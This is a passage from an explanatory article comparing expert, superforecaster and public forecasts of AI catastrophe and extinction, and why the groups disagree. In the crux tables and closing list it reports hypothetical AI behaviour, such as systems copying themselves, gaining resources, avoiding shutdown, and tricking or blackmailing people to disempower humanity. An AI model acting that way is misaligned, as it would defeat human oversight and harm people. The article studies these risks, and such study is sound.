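| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
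| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and for extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how soon the danger would come. Over 90% of the superforecasters' extinction risk for the century falls after 2050, compared with a little over 60% of the experts'.

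The experts were probably more worried than a random group of AI specialists would have been, because of how they were selected, but their 3% isn't unusually high. AI researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, though that question set no deadline and assumed that HLMI would exist.

The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk from AI either. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that one reason may be that people on remote islands could survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI system could look for them. The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time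 of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the closing survey, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 0.004% by 2100. So the experts didn't give high numbers for every risk. The groups agreed on natural risks, which have a long record to study, but disagreed about events with no precedent.

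Agreeing on the arrival of AGI would have closed only a small part of the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060. After the tournament, many of the participants estimated the extinction risk again, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times.

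The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

People who did well at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other participants' forecasts, were less worried. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is only weak support for the low estimates, because the top fifth of AI experts was just five people, and the superforecasters' better scores seem to reflect familiarity with each other more than insight into the future. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often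 discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

### Few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that months of argument would bring the two groups' views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

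Participants also give more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and many superforecasters told him that recent progress was the usual hype. His main success was with a person who thought AI could never understand cause and effect until McCluskey pointed him to existing research on it. Others said that feedback took more than a week to arrive, that they had forgotten their own arguments by then, and that they knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames.

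The tournament is weak evidence that argument can't settle the question, because the debate was often slow and the participants tired. It is better evidence that the gap wasn't a simple misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute later arranged a more focused debate among 22 people, which also produced little agreement.

When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT's release, most kept their forecasts. On the public site Metaculus, by contrast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023, though Alexander notes that the site is especially popular with people who already worry about such risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions, so we can't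 yet tell from their record which group to believe.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' 3%.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample estimated the risk of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first read ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

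The follow-up showed people odds instead of percentages and also gave them examples of very rare events, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Examples like the 1-in-10-million baby encourage very small answers, just as a box marked "%" encourages whole numbers.

The lower answers aren't necessarily better. Both groups in the tournament put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 23,000. An answer of 1 in 15 million for all causes is about 650 times lower, which is far too low to cover even asteroids and volcanoes, let alone nuclear war or AI. Most people probably have no stable opinion about such small probabilities, so their answers depend on how the question is asked.

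An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had settled views. But even if asking for odds had lowered the AI experts' median by only a factor of 100, far less than it lowered the public's, the experts' median would have fallen from 3% to 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

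Comparing forecasts is safer than relying on the absolute figures. Even if the percentage format pushes everyone's answers up, we still learn something when one group gives a much higher figure than another, or when the same people raise their figure after learning that progress will be fast. The institute's newer project is worth attention because it makes many such comparisons.

### A panel that answers every month

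The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and will run for three years. At its launch Murphy and colleagues had recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. They answer a new set of questions roughly every month, and the institute repeats some of them later to see whether opinions have changed.

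Unlike the tournament's experts, LEAP's were chosen for their standing in their fields, not for an interest in extinction risk. In the first three surveys, the institute found no clear differences among the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. That is a little surprising, because economists have a reputation for expecting less from AI than the people who build it.

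### A share of votes is not a probability

In one of the panel's earliest questions, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match at that point. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute reported this expected share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity.

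In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) objected that these are different quantities. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, not 55%.

Two panelists can both answer 23% for different reasons. One is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, because experts never fully agree. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will, so the expected share is also 23%. The first panelist thinks there is almost no chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid", while the second thinks there is a 23% chance. We can't tell from their answers which of them is typical.

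Connacher Murphy, who led the report, at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that forecasters can use an informed crowd's future judgement to settle a question with no clear answer. This is a reasonable way to settle a question, but it doesn't turn a share of the votes into a probability. By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

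Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario wasn't very slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected progress to stall had no matching option, and the choice of scenarios may have nudged people towards expecting faster progress. Murphy replied that "best matching" allows for slower progress than the scenario describes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard was right that the labels could influence people, but nobody asked the question with a different set of scenarios, so we don't know by how much.

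The mistake doesn't affect the panel's main forecasts from 2026. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is a yes-or-no event. It also asked directly for the probabilities of catastrophe.

### Impact and AGI

In April and May 2026, the panel's eighth survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have mattered by 2040. The question used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10.

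The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts gave on average a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that within fourteen years AI will matter at least as much as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by as much. The scale measures the size of AI's effect, so a terrible outcome could also score 10.

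The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these figures imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 50%) and even odds by about 2057. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median date, 2047.

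### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

In the panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a global catastrophe by 2030 and 2050 as well as by 2100. These were the experts' medians:

| AI causes a global catastrophe by | Slow progress up to 2030 | Rapid progress up to 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

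The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Slow progress until then would still allow HLMI in 2045, which may be why the risk in the slow-progress column keeps growing. The forecast risk of a catastrophe by 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, compared with five times as high by 2050 or 2100.

Both worried and unworried panelists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report had the same disagreement.

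The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed two thirds of that risk to AI, and about 30% of the risk to AI if progress is slow.

The experts consider smaller disasters far more likely. The institute asked about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance. The experts most often expected AI to introduce an error into something like a power grid, or somebody to use it for a cyberattack. Many plane crashes kill more than 50 people, so a high probability here doesn't imply a high probability of catastrophe.

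Experts also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### Has the gap between experts and superforecasters closed?

On several questions from 2026 the superforecasters expect as much from AI as the experts do, or more.

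| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average expected impact by 2040 (scale of 1 to 10) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of expected impact fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters raised theirs. In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. The size of that change means little because the two questions defined the technology differently and went to different experts, but its direction fits the other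 results.

These forecasts don't show that the groups now agree about catastrophe, their main disagreement in 2022. The institute's published highlights give median forecasts of an AI catastrophe only for experts. A superforecaster could expect AI to become as important as electricity, and to cause an accident that kills 50 people, without thinking it more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The 2022 superforecasters already expected advanced AI this century but put the chance of extinction at only 0.38%.

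The experts' figures are hard to compare over time because the panels differed. In 2022, about 30 AI specialists, many of them probably drawn from circles that worry about extinction, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, with no assumption about progress. The 2026 panel, which is several times larger and much broader, gives 10% even if progress is rapid. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that experts have become calmer. If anything, these figures suggest that some of the original gap was between people who study existential risk and everybody else, rather than between experts and skilled forecasters.

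Members of the public are less likely than the other groups to think that AI will transform society, do good overall, or cause a serious accident. These views are all consistent with a belief that AI will stay less capable than experts expect. But about two thirds of the public think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, about the same share as among experts, compared with half of the superforecasters.

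### What the panel expects to gain

The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits, using the same scenarios of slow and rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the experts expect large gains, but well short of what Amodei and Kurzweil predict.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert is less optimistic than Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases by about 2036. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make the main difference, since people still die of these diseases because of poverty and poor health care.

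They expect American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. The rapid case amounts to a gain of about two and a half months per year. Kurzweil expects escape velocity, which requires a gain of twelve months per year, by 2035.

If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate. Economists forecast 3.5% for the United States in a similar scenario. The experts also see a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Poorer countries would gain less, with growth staying near 6% even if progress is rapid. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so that poor countries could no longer grow the way they usually have.

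The panel doesn't expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whether progress is slow or rapid. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic hardly changed the average. Some expected the new wealth to go to a minority, and feared that people who lost their work to machines would lose their sense of purpose.

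## Why the two sides do not persuade each other

Participants in the 2022 tournament argued for months, but few changed their minds, and nobody was sure why. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out. It paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to spend eight weeks on one main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

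### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, all of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of them. In the project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

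The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
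| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Afterwards, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics' arguments also had little to do with the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had reacted more seriously to the release of GPT-4 than they had expected.

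The gap remains even when the question doesn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' medians were 32% and 1%.

Adversarial collaborations often end without anyone clearly changing their mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars could at least run studies together to test their theories, whereas nobody can run an experiment to test a forecast about the year 2100.

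### Did they misunderstand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists matched well. The concerned group correctly reported that sceptics think extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thinks alignment is hard, progress is faster than people predicted, and companies have reasons to be careless.

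A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland raised the same issue about Carlsmith's premises. An estimate can change enormously depending on whether safety or catastrophe is treated as the outcome that needs explaining. A sceptic could accept that alignment is hard and still treat safety as the normal outcome.

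Disagreement about today's facts doesn't explain much either. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments guests made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Guests with opposite views on existential risk disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about the present. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what current AI can do. They differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

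The guests of one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and the models had to infer steps that speakers left unsaid. But Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions mattered much more when guests discussed whether AI could be a real companion than when they discussed extinction. This suggests that their method can detect a clash of values, and that the dispute about extinction mostly isn't one.

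### Looking for a question that would settle it

Answering a good crux can resolve even a large disagreement. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen. By 2030 they will know, and almost all of their disagreement will disappear.

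The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would have a clear answer by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how likely each person should consider a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

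They scored the questions in two ways. One, the value of information, measures how much a person can expect the answer to change their estimate. For example, someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and see a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it can, their estimate rises to 28%, and if it can't, their estimate falls to about 16%. This question gives only about 2% of the information they would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, but it would have ranked among the concerned group's best questions.

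The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. It is negative if the answer will probably push their views further apart.

The table shows the median answers to some of the most important questions. For comparison, the groups began with median risk estimates of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk by 2100 if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
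| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Most experts on alignment accept a solution in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
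| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% |

The question of whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities reduced disagreement the most. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. One typical pair started 22.7 percentage points apart, at 0.2% and 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, the concerned participant's forecast rises to 30.5%, the sceptic's hardly moves, and the gap grows to about 30 points. If they don't, the concerned participant's forecast falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts put the chance of the finding at 22%, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than before. On Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic score, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

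The median sceptic would become ten times as worried after an alarming discovery, but thought there was only a 1% chance of one. So the best crux found would bring the two sides closer mainly by reassuring the concerned group if years passed without such a discovery.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. In both groups, the median person's estimate of the risk did not depend on whether American growth averaged 4% a year, AI wrote successful apps and published review articles, or governments required tests of AI systems before release. Both groups also changed their estimates very little when they imagined AI solving new mathematical problems, which it has since done.

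### Why forecasts for 2030 explain so little

The two groups disagree about more than the next few years, since their estimates of the risk still differ when they assume the same events. Assuming that evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median estimate is 25% and the sceptical group's is 1%.

Part of the reason is that a confident sceptic can't expect the answer to any question, however well chosen, to change their estimate much. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise to 1%, because a higher chance would already make the average more than 0.1%.

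Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. The concerned group gave a 43% chance to a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070, and the sceptics gave it 2%. Of all 22 participants, ten thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to produce that growth would be dangerous, while others reasoned that the growth would mean people had learned to control AI. Economists and technologists could therefore agree on whether explosive growth is coming and still disagree about the danger.

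The short list of questions may have left out a better crux. The organisers also didn't ask how people would respond to several alarming events together, though the combination could raise a sceptic's concern much more than any single event.

### Closer about the next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

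| When AI causes at least one of these | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Many of the sceptics therefore expect serious trouble from AI, but later than the concerned group does. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups differ much more on when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

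The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Even if AI can do more than 95% of mental work, many important tasks may still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI may take much longer to learn physical skills than mental ones, and it would need physical skills to gain power over factories and farms. People may also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

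The two sides agree less about the long run than 40% and 30% suggest, because the list combines human extinction with a world in which people are alive but miserable. They remained far apart on extinction itself, with the concerned group giving a median probability of 12% that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 and the sceptical group giving 0.02%. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years. The table is good evidence that the dispute is partly about timing, but weak evidence that the two sides nearly agree about the eventual outcome.

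### Who has to prove the case?

Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement also comes from basic assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the world. The two groups disagreed about which part of history is the right comparison for AI.

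The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that they have to, because no technology has ever wiped out humanity. A sceptic can point to that history, while anyone who predicts a break from it has to explain how the break would happen. Another reader replied that needing an explanation doesn't make it more reliable. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, this reader said, and this one had failed to persuade a group with an excellent forecasting record.

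That reply is a good reason for caution about any detailed story of catastrophe. But the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could look back on the extinction of their own species, and because almost all the tools in it were less capable than the people who used them. A rule about the burden of proof also can't replace a forecast, since a forecaster with thin evidence still has to choose between 0.1%, 5% and 25%.

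### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

The sceptics in the collaboration knew the arguments well, but many AI experts may not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They said how far they agreed with nine statements, including these:

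| Statement | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

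(Field's abstract rounds the first figure to 78%.)

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it won't have its own goals, that people can switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to protect itself, and they want more caution. These clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps, since Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak. Also, 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought people overstate the risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

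Field writes that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, a basic part of the argument that AI may seek power. But his detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think that we can always turn AI off. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

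The correlation behind this was −0.30, the strongest he reported between knowledge of safety ideas and these beliefs, and it accounts for about 9% of the variation in opinion. It could arise in at least three ways. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry. People who already worry might read about it. Or the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are worried, might produce much of the pattern.

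A critic could just as easily use the same survey to conclude that worry comes from not knowing enough engineering. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a technical topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. That correlation was almost as strong, at 0.28.

Field tested the effect of reading more directly. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the warnings didn't clearly shift them more than the news article did. The test was weak, though, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the questions that followed.

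The collaboration was a much stronger test. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and ended with an estimate of 0.12%, so ignorance can't explain every sceptic's doubts. But the organisers had chosen people whose estimates were still below 1% after a tournament, and these are some of the hardest people to persuade. An AI researcher who has never heard the arguments might respond differently. The evidence suggests that some people have little concern because they are unfamiliar with the subject, and that some people study the risk because it already interests them, but nobody has measured the size of either effect.

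### Inside and outside the companies

Groups also differ in kinds of knowledge other than knowledge of safety research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

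They agreed on much. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI to become very good at coding first and then take over more and more of the research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path forward through many small improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would need a new idea, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce the kind of idea that changes a field, since even experts can't recognise one in advance. Many people on both sides thought that choosing good research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying out experiments.

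The two groups also work in different cultures. Company researchers said their leaders encourage them to discuss self-improvement, and they had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. Academics said theirs rewards criticism, and that someone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Conitzer traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. He also thinks the old division between academics, industry and futurists has faded, because current AI can do so much that people need to speculate less.

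Field and colleagues didn't choose their participants at random, and 157 of the 182 people they invited didn't take part. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but we can't use them to estimate how common each view is.

### Friends, employers and motives

The collaboration produced some evidence that people believe what their colleagues believe. Of the questions with an answer by 2030, each group found it most informative to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about other superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Nanda and Soares. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the alignment researchers said they wouldn't change their estimates at all if those researchers became much less worried. The concerned group paid somewhat more attention to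 superforecasters than the sceptics did to alignment researchers.

It can be reasonable to change your mind when people whose judgement you trust change theirs, because they have probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the likelier explanation. But it can also prevent a group from changing its view, because if every superforecaster waits for the typical superforecaster to change, none of them will change first.

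People also accuse each other of having something to gain. One reader of the institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers are more likely to be biased than superforecasters, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters would lose little by raising an estimate to 2%, but their reputation is also at stake, since it rests on methods that have worked well for ordinary questions. The institute also noticed possible personality differences. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

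Employers could also push their staff's views in either direction. Some interviewees pointed out that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do, because they have to impress investors. Academics have to impress reviewers, so they have a reason to avoid claims that sound like science fiction. But interviewees also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the leading companies, so company staff might expect faster progress even if their employers had no influence on them. Conitzer thinks many of the worried employees are sincere, and doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do.

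These suspicions are plausible on both sides, and a biased person can still have a good argument, so suspicion of bias is a poor way to decide who is right. It is more useful as a reason to discount agreement within a group, because ten colleagues who talk every day don't provide ten independent opinions.

Even people with the same worries can have different futures in mind. At a safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be acceptable to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that some people were picturing a stronger version of today's AI, some AI that runs its own factories, and some AI whose ideas people couldn't understand at all.

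### The cruxes that remain

These are the questions on which a change of mind would do most to change a person's level of concern:

- How soon after AI matches people at most mental work will it surpass them at everything that brings power? The collaboration's two groups put the point at which AI displaces humans about 400 years apart.
- Can AI come up with good research ideas, or only carry out other people's? An intelligence explosion is much more likely if it can do both.
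- How often will capable systems develop goals that lead them to harm people? The concerned group expects this to be common unless developers prevent it, while the sceptics see it as one possibility among many.
- Can people solve alignment before it is urgent? An accepted solution would have cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics' estimate wouldn't have changed.
- Could an AI system that wanted to kill or disempower everyone actually do it? The sceptics think it would need advanced robots and a way to reach people in remote places. The concerned group thinks it could use computer networks and pay, trick or blackmail people into helping.
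- Will smaller disasters come first, and will governments and companies respond well to them?
- How much should a theoretical argument count against a long record of human survival? No event by 2030 is likely to settle this one, and it affects how people answer all the others.

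## What has happened since the forecasts were made

Many of the people who made forecasts about 2100 also made forecasts about 2024, 2025 and 2026, many of which can now be checked. The past two years have also brought evidence on whether AI can do AI research and whether its developers can control it. In 2022, forecasters could mostly only argue about these questions.

### How fast AI has improved

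Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, which made those rules hard to beat.

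On AI, the superforecasters and the experts both expected too little. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

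One unlikely event proves little, since things with a 2% chance do happen, but four in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck. On each question the experts gave the real outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together the four results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same improvement in language models produced all of them, so the true figure is a good deal lower.

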